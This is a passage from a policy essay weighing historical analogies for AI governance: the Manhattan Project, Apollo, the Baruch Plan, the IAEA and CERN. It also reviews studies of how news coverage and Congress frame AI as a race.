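The popular lesson is weakest on secrecy. Groves divided the work so that people knew only what their own jobs required, and most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were helping to make a bomb. This secrecy could have killed some of them. The physicist Emilio Segrè found staff there storing enriched uranium in amounts that might have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them that one was possible. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger, but he had to persuade the Army to let him.

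Secrecy probably helped against Germany. German physicists wrongly measured how well graphite would work in a reactor and gave up on it. The Americans kept their own, better result out of the journals, and the Germans never found the mistake.

Secrecy was much less effective against the Soviet Union. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (Windows on Theory, 2023) describes the project as "secret to the public but public to the US' adversaries". Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that something was going on when the names of leading American physicists disappeared from the journals. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, then supplied details. Ord reports that Soviet scientists learned from espionage in 1943 that plutonium could make a bomb, and that news of American and British reactors led them to correct an error in their own designs. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the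 Army published an official account of the project, then cut a sentence about a problem with reactors from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised from the cut that the problem was important.

Ord uses these leaks to warn against putting off AI safety research. In Hatz's summary, Ord argues that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the key ideas in AI would leak about as fast as the bomb's did.

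The history supports Ord's claim about leaks better than his claim that rivals would be close behind. The Soviet Union had a good description of the plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945 but did not test one until August 1949, because it was short of uranium and had to build the reactors and plants. Historians commonly think the spies saved it a year or two. The Americans therefore kept their lead for four years after their secrets leaked, which is a long time in AI. The force of Ord's warning depends on what a rival steals. If it learns a training method, it still needs the chips to use it, much as the Soviets needed uranium. But a rival that steals the weights of a finished model, the numbers that make it work, could erase the lead in days, because it can run the model almost at once on far less hardware than the developer needed to train it.

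The Manhattan Project depended on British help. American scientists spent two years considering a type of uranium bomb that would have fizzled, until the British told them about the problem and how to solve it. But in 1946 Congress cut off most of the exchange of nuclear information with Britain.

The race itself was partly imaginary. The United States feared a German bomb, but Ord finds it puzzling that the Americans and British did so little to spy on the German programme. Germany had decided against a full-scale effort by mid-1942, shortly before the American one began in earnest. Late in 1944, Allied investigators captured papers showing that the Germans were nowhere near a weapon. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards on grounds of conscience. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. (American intelligence later made the opposite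 mistake about the Soviet Union, whose first bomb it thought most likely to come in 1953.)

The Diff's *Longreads open thread*, summarising a history by the engineering writer Brian Potter, gives two reasons why work on the bomb continued. The bomb might shorten the war against Japan, and the project's leaders did not want to have wasted an unprecedented sum. In June 1945 a group of the project's scientists in Chicago argued in the Franck Report that using the bomb without warning would set off an arms race, but they did not change the decision. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, found the scientists' reasons for carrying on, as recorded in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, "eerily similar" to some of those he hears from AI developers. If he is right, it would be unwise to assume that an AI programme begun out of fear of a rival would stop once the rival fell behind.

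### Apollo

Apollo appeals to people who want a public goal with a deadline. Kennedy set one, and the public could see on television whether NASA met it. Congress funded the programme generously. Barnhart notes that space spending peaked at over 4% of the federal budget, when defence took about 43%. Apollo and the Manhattan Project took similar shares of the economy in their peak years.

Prestige explains Kennedy's choice of the Moon better than science or defence does. According to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, Eisenhower did not believe that prestige decided contests between great powers, and Kennedy disagreed. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and days later a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed. Kennedy then sent his vice president a memo asking for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". The next year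 he told NASA's administrator, in a meeting he secretly recorded, "I'm not that interested in space." Both records were private, and the memo predates the decision. The Moon landing was also exclusive, conspicuous and easy to understand, as Barnhart's theory predicts.

That should worry anyone who wants an Apollo program for AI. A country racing for prestige has reason to prefer a dramatic demonstration to less visible work, such as making AI systems reliable or helping hospitals use them well. Barnhart also expects a leading country to ignore such a contest until its rank seems threatened and then to spend too much.

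The Apollo deadline contributed to the deaths of three astronauts in January 1967, when a fire broke out in their spacecraft on the launch pad. The cabin was full of pure oxygen, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew no crews for about 21 months. It still landed astronauts on the Moon first because the Soviet program was in trouble. The Soviet government did not formally commit to landing a cosmonaut until 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and its Moon rocket never flew successfully.

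Most speeches about winning the space race overlook Kennedy's attempts to cooperate with the Soviet Union. In June 1961 he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they go to the Moon together, and Khrushchev turned him down. Kennedy proposed a joint expedition again in September 1963, this time publicly at the United Nations. Members of Congress who had voted for a race disliked the idea, and Congress soon barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. On 12 November, ten days before his death, Kennedy told NASA to draw up proposals for working with the Soviets. Historians disagree about how serious he was, since the offer might have been a way to cut costs or improve relations after the Cuban missile crisis. Either way, the race he had started for prestige had become difficult for him to call off.

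### Where critics think the comparisons mislead

Gibbons argues that writers on AI and nuclear weapons have neglected three subjects: who is in command, how to keep the technology safe, and talk of a Manhattan Project. On command, she grants that a president and the head of an AI company can each make a grave decision alone. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the American president. But ordering a launch is a different kind of decision from releasing a product to the public and seeing how people use it, which no government has ever done with nuclear weapons.

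Nuclear history offers some help on safety, though not much that AI developers could copy directly. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. For complex technologies, the two sides had to work closely and trust each other, because each risked exposing its own secrets. AI safety methods could well fall into this group, since a company may not be able to explain how it controls a model without revealing how it built the model.

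Gibbons concludes more broadly that the American government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. That is hard to reconcile with the third subject on her list, a Manhattan Project, because the purpose of such a project is to save time.

The historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison is too comforting. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people who feel uncertain turn to history and choose a story that ends well, usually without saying so. They talk much more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. He concedes that a hopeful story can rally people, but fears that it makes them underestimate how new the situation is. His criticism fits the White House's use of the comparison better than the other uses. The French foreign minister, for example, brought up the atom at the Security Council to alarm his audience.

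Tooze's other objection, about money and ownership, appeared in a Financial Times column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026). He writes that the bomb was a model of state-led industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash and later turned to Wall Street. When the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe, people suspect them of wanting regulations that would protect their own position. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze adds a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

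This is a strong objection, but it overstates the divide between public and private in the 1940s. Groves relied heavily on companies. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government owned the plant. The difference is in who controlled the goal and who stood to profit. The multiyear contracts proposed by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission would also rely on private companies, but AI companies would presumably expect to keep their models and make a profit.

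The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees a political use in this gap. It says that companies present any restraint on their power as unpatriotic, as though it were an attempt to block Apollo or the Manhattan Project. On this account, companies use the prestige of two government programmes to resist government control.

### Urgency and state capacity

Defenders can reply to most of these objections that people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI want the government to treat AI as urgent and use its full capacity to organise money, people and supplies, and that none of them thinks a language model is like a bomb. President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, fits this reading. It calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (as reproduced in Moon of Alabama, 2025). Ord also defends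 using the history of one technology to think about a different one. He lists several differences between the two cases, including the absence of a world war and the larger role of companies, and treats the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

The historical record supports much of the defenders' case. The bomb effort drifted for three years because it lacked political commitment and a competent manager, both of which a government could supply. A government might similarly help AI development by speeding up the construction of power stations or protecting laboratories from spies.

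But the reply makes the analogy much weaker. A comparison that is only about urgency does not show that AI is urgent, so anyone who wants to move as fast as in 1942 still has to give evidence about China or some other danger. The capacity argument also depends on whether companies would fund the work themselves. No company in 1942 would have built a plant to enrich uranium for a weapon, so the government had to pay for it. AI companies are already building data centres at enormous expense, and public money might largely replace private money. State capacity also does not give an AGI programme a clear finish line.

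### Would an AGI crash programme invite sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises a different objection, that an AGI Manhattan Project would be dangerous even if the government ran it well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They also start from nuclear history, but from the Cold War rather than the building of the bomb.

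Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting the other to destroy it in return. Because each side was vulnerable, the other had less reason to fear an attack and strike first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a bid for superintelligence would create a similar situation. The winner might be able to disarm or dominate everyone else, and if the developers lost control of the system, everyone might suffer. Either outcome would gravely threaten a rival, so it would have good reason to stop the project before it finished.

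The rival would also have the means to sabotage the project. It could start with espionage, then move to hidden sabotage, such as bribing an employee to corrupt a training run. It could then launch cyberattacks on power supplies and data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. A large public programme would make its purpose plain and give the rival obvious targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it is already close to the default. They want governments to strengthen it by making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres away from cities and eventually allowing some inspection.

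AI deterrence resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas in the AI version a country threatens to attack first, while its rival is still developing the technology. The better precedents are therefore attempts to stop nuclear programmes, which had mixed results. During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly sabotaged a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactors. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project and copied it rather than attacking it, but it was an American ally at the time and had little chance of reaching the sites. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme.

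Critics of the proposal doubt that a country would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a decisive advance in AI might come from a better algorithm that satellites can't detect. A would-be saboteur also has no agreed point at which to treat ordinary commercial progress as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that the biggest data centres are hard to hide and that AI companies are easy to spy on. That may be true now, but companies and governments that took the threat seriously would try to change it by tightening security and spreading their computers across more sites.

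Another objection is that the threat may not be believable. Bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war far worse than losing a technology race, and milder sabotage might only cause a few months' delay. In the previous section's invented race, rushing against a careful rival at low risk was worth 89 and taking care was worth 50. If successful sabotage leaves the rushing side with nothing, it has to succeed about 44% of the time before taking care is better. A leader who expects to repair the damage quickly would still rush.

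These objections weaken the claim that sabotage would keep the peace more than they weaken the warning about a crash programme. A rival could try to stop an AGI project without a reliable way of doing so, and a failed attempt could still start a conflict. The Commission's recommendation for a Manhattan Project-like programme does not address that danger, and the original project offers little guidance because its main target never had a serious chance to attack it.

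## The IAEA, CERN and the Baruch Plan against the historical record

Less than a year after Hiroshima, some of the people who had built the atomic bomb helped write a plan to put the technology under international control, but governments never adopted it. In the 1950s, governments created the IAEA and CERN, with much narrower mandates. Some people who call for an IAEA or a CERN for AI want it to have powers that only the earlier plan would have granted.

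### What the 1946 plans would have controlled

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, for a policy on atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a government power corporation in Tennessee, chaired them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wrote much of their report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

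In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants argued that inspection alone would fail. If every country could mine uranium and run reactors as long as it made no weapons, inspectors would have to work out the real purpose of a great many lawful operations. The consultants wanted to outlaw these operations for everyone except a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries and every plant that could make bomb material. Anyone else's uranium mine would then be a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose.

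Countries and companies would keep the safer work, such as running research reactors, making medical isotopes and eventually operating power stations, with licences and fuel from the authority. The authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, because the consultants believed that inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognise a new danger. It would spread its plants around the world so that no country would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

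The plan relied partly on the authority leasing out "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which the consultants mistakenly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing the material in this way was technically impossible.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the authority but changed the terms. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no country should be able to veto the punishment. He also wanted as little interference as possible with private business. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

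| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Mostly private, under licence and inspection | Countries keep them |
| Plants that can make bomb material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority manages them and owns what they make | Countries keep them |
| Research reactors and power stations | National or private, under licence | National or private, under licence | Countries keep them |
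| American bombs | The United States hands them over in stages | The United States gives them up once the whole system works | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Punishment | No fixed penalties | Fixed penalties and no veto | Each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

### Why the plans failed

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The commission stopped work in 1949, and the UN dissolved it in 1952.

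One problem was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch wanted a survey of uranium supplies near the start, before the United States gave up anything comparable. The Americans could have seen the results, then abandoned the plan and kept their bombs. Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, since the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

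Any inspection system open enough to assure the Americans that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme would also have let foreigners see much of Soviet industry, which Stalin regarded as a serious danger. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both sides.

Neither the Soviet nor the American government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway's study of cables from Stalin's files for the Wilson Center, shows that Stalin agreed in November 1946 to add international inspection to the Soviet proposals after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking them for leaving it out. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly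 to last for years. Groves, who managed the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

People draw two lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan's failure. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will likewise object to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a better plan would probably have failed too, unless circumstances had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. The timing supports their view, because Stalin's programme began ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Baruch's terms made the plan easier to reject, but the Soviet Union might well have rejected a fairer offer too.

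### How the IAEA began

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan to the UN, which he called Atoms for Peace. He warned that the Soviet Union now had the bomb too, and suggested that countries with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) uses the same speech to support competition, arguing for clear federal rules that would secure American leadership in AI.

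Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and slow the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear power respectable, draw attention away from the atom's military uses and shape the new world order. The Soviet government was sceptical at first, but joined the talks because it saw a chance for influence and scientific contacts and did not want the United States to dominate nuclear energy abroad. There it sided with India and other developing countries in opposing strict inspections.

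The IAEA opened in 1957 with far less power than the authority the consultants had proposed in 1946. It owned no mines or reactors, and it had no fuel reserve of its own until 2019. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that a practical reason for giving up on owning the mines was that uranium had turned out to be much more common than people believed in 1946.

Sharing the technology also helped India carry out its first nuclear test, in 1974, with plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Vermeer accepts that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced much of the system that now restrains that spread. An AI agency that offered advanced models or chips to attract members would take a similar risk.

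### What the inspectors do

The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. In a country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons, they work roughly like this:

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the plants that hold it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of the material that arrives, leaves and stays, and the government sends reports to Vienna.
3. Inspectors visit and compare the accounts with what is there. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for a laboratory.
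4. Seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved material between visits.
5. The IAEA draws a conclusion about each country every year. If something is wrong, its board of 35 countries can declare a breach and report it to the Security Council.

The accounting is simple in principle. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA assumes that a country might be able to make a bomb from 8 kg.

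Measurement errors make it much harder to account for plutonium at big plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error would amount to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also need seals and cameras.

The IAEA acquired these powers slowly. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors, and for years it could inspect only the plants and materials that a government had agreed to submit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, greatly widened its reach. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to get them and to open all their nuclear material to the IAEA. In return, they could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had already tested a bomb promised to work towards disarmament. Those five did not have to accept the same inspections. Hatz reports Boudreaux's view that the treaty became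 possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

The treaty still left a large gap, because inspectors spent nearly all their time on what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997, forty years after the IAEA was founded, its board approved an additional agreement that lets inspectors ask for much more information, visit undeclared places and take swabs to look for traces of secret work. More than 140 countries now have such an agreement in force, but joining is voluntary.

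### Would an IAEA work for AI?

The most common objection to an IAEA for AI is that inspectors can weigh plutonium but not software. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, reply that all computing is physical because it takes machines, space and energy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a system based on this. Companies would tell their governments before training a very large model, and an international agency would check that each government was enforcing the rules. Countries that refused could not import the most advanced chips. How far this answers the objection depends on how closely chips resemble uranium, which is discussed in the next part.

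Another objection is that private companies lead in AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the US government may be reluctant to restrain companies whose work gives it a military advantage. But the IAEA already inspects privately owned plants. A treaty binds the government, which then makes inspection a condition of a company's licence. Belfield thinks an AI agency could focus on the five to ten biggest companies.

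The main difficulty is that the companies building the most advanced AI are mostly in the United States and China. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same rules might inspect every country except the two that matter most. OpenAI's proposal to inspect the most capable systems wherever they are would therefore go beyond anything the IAEA has done.

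Critics also say that countries agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons but do not agree about AI. McNamara mentions experts who see little hard evidence that AI threatens human survival, and nothing comparable to Hiroshima has happened with AI. Röhrlich thinks this account oversimplifies the nuclear history. Several founders of the nuclear system did not believe they could stop the weapons from spreading. Hiroshima also did not produce an agreement in 1946, even though the memory was fresh. Governments joined the IAEA for technology and influence as well as safety, so they might join an AI agency without agreeing on the risk. They would probably need to agree before accepting costly limits on their own companies.

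In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a different criticism. They argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how others treat its owner, whereas AI gives an advantage by degrees. The NPT could therefore draw a line at building a bomb, while an AI treaty would have to pick a point on a sliding scale and defend it. Röhrlich's history partly answers this. She points out that most nuclear crises have been arguments about where peaceful work ends, and that governments negotiated the limits because the technology did not supply them. The answer is only partial because those governments could still argue back from a bomb test.

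The last common objection is that the IAEA can't force states to comply. In 1992 its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused to allow further inspections, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Backovsky and Bryson rightly cite this as proof of the agency's independence, but the United States still invaded Iraq that month. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although Iran was still a member of the NPT.

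The overall record is better than these cases suggest. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever built them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. It is hard to say how much the IAEA contributed, because American military alliances and pressure also kept several countries from building a bomb. The inspectors probably helped most with governments that were willing to forgo nuclear weapons if they could be sure their neighbours were doing the same.

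### Where chips differ from uranium

There are good reasons to compare chips to uranium. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are expensive and very hard to make. Belfield finds the supply of chips more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium powder or liquid, since each chip can carry its own number. Belfield suggests a register of advanced chips, with random checks on who holds them.

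Undeclared chips are harder to find than undeclared nuclear material. Nuclear material gives off radiation, and work on it leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later. Chips leave no such trace, and a smuggler can carry many of them in a suitcase. Very large data centres are hard to hide, but their owners could split them into smaller ones and lose some speed.

Inspectors who find the chips still need to know what the chips are being used for, because the same chip can train a dangerous model, recommend films or forecast the weather. The same problem led the consultants of 1946 to reject inspection by itself. Governments can't adopt the consultants' solution and ban everyone else's data centres without shutting down much of the digital economy. Belfield describes a possible way round the problem, in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to random chips. A chip that does not answer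 in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. An inspector could use this to check that supposedly idle chips really are idle, but not to find out what a busy chip is computing.

The amount of computing that matters also changes. The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its yardstick for decades because the physics stays the same, but AI researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a dangerous ability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 of the same chips in five years, and fewer of the newer, faster ones. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller data centres to cover the same models. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would seriously weaken his case.

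The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model exists. A plant that loses plutonium to theft has less of it, and the accounts should eventually show the loss, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy can be copied again. If a company has published the weights, thousands of people may already have them. Counting chips can help inspectors see who is able to train the next very large model, but it gives them almost no help in tracing copies of existing ones.

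Even the scarcity of chips might not last. The consultants of 1946 expected to control the bomb by controlling uranium because they thought it was scarce, but within about ten years that proved wrong. High prices and American export controls now give other countries strong reasons to make their own advanced chips. A treaty that relies on there being only three or four suppliers could be out of date by the time governments finish negotiating it.

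### CERN and the three things people want from it

CERN began in response to a different problem, the postwar move of many of Europe's best physicists to the United States, which had much larger machines. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949, and the American physicist Isidor Rabi took up the idea at a UNESCO meeting in 1950. The founding governments signed a treaty in 1953, and it came into force in September 1954.

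CERN's founders avoided the subjects most likely to divide them. Some early planners wanted a nuclear reactor, but reactors had military and commercial uses, so CERN went ahead with particle accelerators alone. Under its treaty, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. In 1993 it gave away the software behind the World Wide Web.

Each CERN member pays according to its national income, and together they contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Most of the scientists who use CERN's machines work for universities and institutes elsewhere. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was a member during the Cold War, but CERN's scientists worked with physicists from both. In 2024 CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia because of the war in Ukraine.

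People who call for a "CERN for AI" can mean at least three things, and European officials have also used the name for their own spending programmes.

The most modest version is shared computing, in which governments buy chips together and let researchers use them. CERN shows that countries can split the cost of expensive equipment fairly for seventy years. But CERN still uses an accelerator it first switched on in 1959, whereas an AI chip can fall well behind within a few years. CERN's members took about fourteen years from approving the Large Hadron Collider, its biggest machine, to switching it on. If governments took that long to buy AI chips, the chips they had originally approved would be outdated. Researchers can also rent chips from companies, which they could never do with a particle collider.

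CERN's record best supports a public research laboratory for AI. Scientists there could study how models work or how to test whether they are safe, and publish their findings. Companies have less reason to pay for such work when rivals can use the results for free. The laboratory would face two problems that CERN has mostly avoided. AI companies can pay researchers far more than a public body can, and they own the most capable models. Without access to those models, the laboratory might end up studying obsolete systems.

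The most ambitious proposal modelled on CERN is a single international project to build AGI, but CERN's record offers it very little support. CERN has never been the only place to do particle physics. It competed for decades with American laboratories, and nobody expected the winner to gain power over the loser. An AGI project would probably have to keep its weights secret, which is incompatible with CERN's rule that results be published or made generally available. It would also have to decide who controls the finished system, and CERN's members have never had to divide control of anything comparable.

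Belfield's proposal for a joint project between the United States, its allies and AI companies differs greatly from CERN. He wants to bring the largest training runs together in very secure facilities, which he thinks would be safer and more legitimate than leaving them to big companies or one government. The wartime atomic partnership between the United States and Britain is a closer precedent, though it barely outlasted the war. If rivals also joined and nobody else could build such systems, the closest precedent would be the Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed in 1946 but never created.

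### How the three compare

| | Baruch Plan | IAEA | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | All the major powers, including rivals | Nearly every country, including rivals | Mostly European countries |
| What they share | Control of dangerous plants, and in the end the knowledge | Peaceful technology and a system of checks | Costs, machines and results |
| What stays secret | American bomb designs, until the system is working | Weapons work and the confidential details that inspectors see | Very little |
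| How long it took | Governments argued for about three years and built nothing | Three and a half years from Eisenhower's speech to opening, then forty more to gain its present powers | Nearly five years from first proposal to treaty, then five more to its first large accelerator |

CERN could be open because little of what it shared was dangerous. The IAEA brought rivals together partly because it did not try to control their weapons. The Baruch Plan would have required rivals to give up control of something dangerous and valuable, as the boldest AI proposals would.

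The IAEA's slow growth was more tolerable because a country usually needs years and some very large facilities to build a bomb. Inspectors had time to learn from their failure in Iraq before many other countries could exploit the same weaknesses. AI companies, by contrast, release more capable models every few months. Backovsky and Bryson, who admire the IAEA, say that the world certainly can't wait twelve years for an AI equivalent.

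## How often the comparisons appear in news coverage and in Congress

Researchers have counted how often American journalists and politicians describe AI as a race, but have paid much less attention to how often anyone mentions Sputnik, the Manhattan Project or the IAEA. The largest count stops in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### News coverage from 2012 to 2020

Imbrie and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and 3,207 of those (2.6%) used at least one of four frames.

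| Frame | What it says about AI | Matches, 2012–2020 | Matches in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Countries or companies are racing to develop it | 1,702 | 728 |
| World Without Work | It will replace human workers | 688 | 301 |
| Economic Gold Rush | It will create enormous wealth | 670 | 337 |
| Killer Robots | It will choose and attack targets by itself | 480 | 96 |

The matches add up to more than 3,207 because articles with two frames were counted twice. Competition was by far the most common frame, but it appeared in only about 1.4% of the articles that mentioned AI. Its share peaked in 2015, fell and then levelled off. The high number for 2020 is therefore mostly due to journalists writing much more about AI by then.

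The competition total counts "Sputnik" together with words such as "rivalry" when they appear within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it can't show how many articles drew the analogy. The study's listed search terms also include "Cold War", but not the Manhattan Project, Apollo, CERN or the IAEA. The researchers published their code, so someone could fairly easily rerun the search for "Sputnik" alone.

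About 30% of the matches (509 of 1,702) came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which companies pay to distribute press releases. By comparison, 105 came from The New York Times. An announcement of an "AI competition" for students could also have matched.

The search also missed relevant articles. When the researchers read a sample of 250 articles, they found six that used a frame the search had missed. At that rate, it would have missed about 3,000 articles in all, nearly as many as it found, though the sample is too small to make that estimate precise. The news database also left out The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, which closely cover Washington's arguments about China.

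### Whose attention moved first

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tried to find out whether the press influences politicians or follows them, which a count of articles can't show. He compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He searched them for words that signalled an ethics, innovation or competition frame.

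Schiff's list of competition words includes "Sputnik", but also "China", "Russia", "military", "ahead" and "rivalry", so a match doesn't show that an article drew a historical analogy. The results also depend heavily on the counting rules. Schiff found the competition frame in 69% of the Times articles about AI, while Imbrie and colleagues found it in roughly 3%. The years differ somewhat, but the main reason for the gap is that Schiff counted any article containing one of his words, and long articles about AI often mention China or the military.

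The method suits tweets better because they are short. Schiff checked it by reading 1,000 tweets from Congress himself. The computer was right about 98% of the tweets it labeled as using the competition frame, and it identified 79% of all the tweets that used the frame.

When messages from two groups are both rising, it can look as if one is influencing the other, so Schiff adjusted each group's weekly message totals for long-term trends. He also adjusted for the tendency of one week to resemble the last. He first tested whether one group posted more than expected in the same weeks that another did. He then put all three groups into one model to test whether a jump in one group's attention led to changes in the others over the following weeks.

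For AI in general, the public seemed to lead. In a week when public tweeting was unusually high (one standard deviation up), members of Congress posted about 1.5 extra tweets on AI, 22% more than their weekly average. An equally large rise in Times coverage went with 13% more tweets from Congress. When Congress tweeted more, the public tweeted only about 2% more. The second test also suggested that the public led, but the order of events is less certain than these results suggest, because the links weakened and were no longer statistically significant when Schiff changed the first test to use only earlier weeks.

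He found no such pattern for the competition frame, where none of the three groups' attention predicted another's in either test. Yet the frame's share of Congress's AI tweets grew from almost zero in early 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019. Schiff suggests that on these questions members of Congress may listen to military and foreign-policy experts rather than the public.

That may be right, but his tests were poorly suited to finding out. Members of Congress posted only about one competition tweet a week, so a modest effect would have been very hard to detect. The adjustment for trends also removed the slow rise over three years, the change that most needs explaining. And the data did not include the White House, think tanks or AI companies, any of which could have spread the frame.

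### What speakers said in six Senate hearings

Close reading can pick up comparisons that a word search would miss. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She marked passages and grouped them by the beliefs about AI that speakers shared. The three that stood out were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because their AI carries American values. She calls the last one "AI nationalism".

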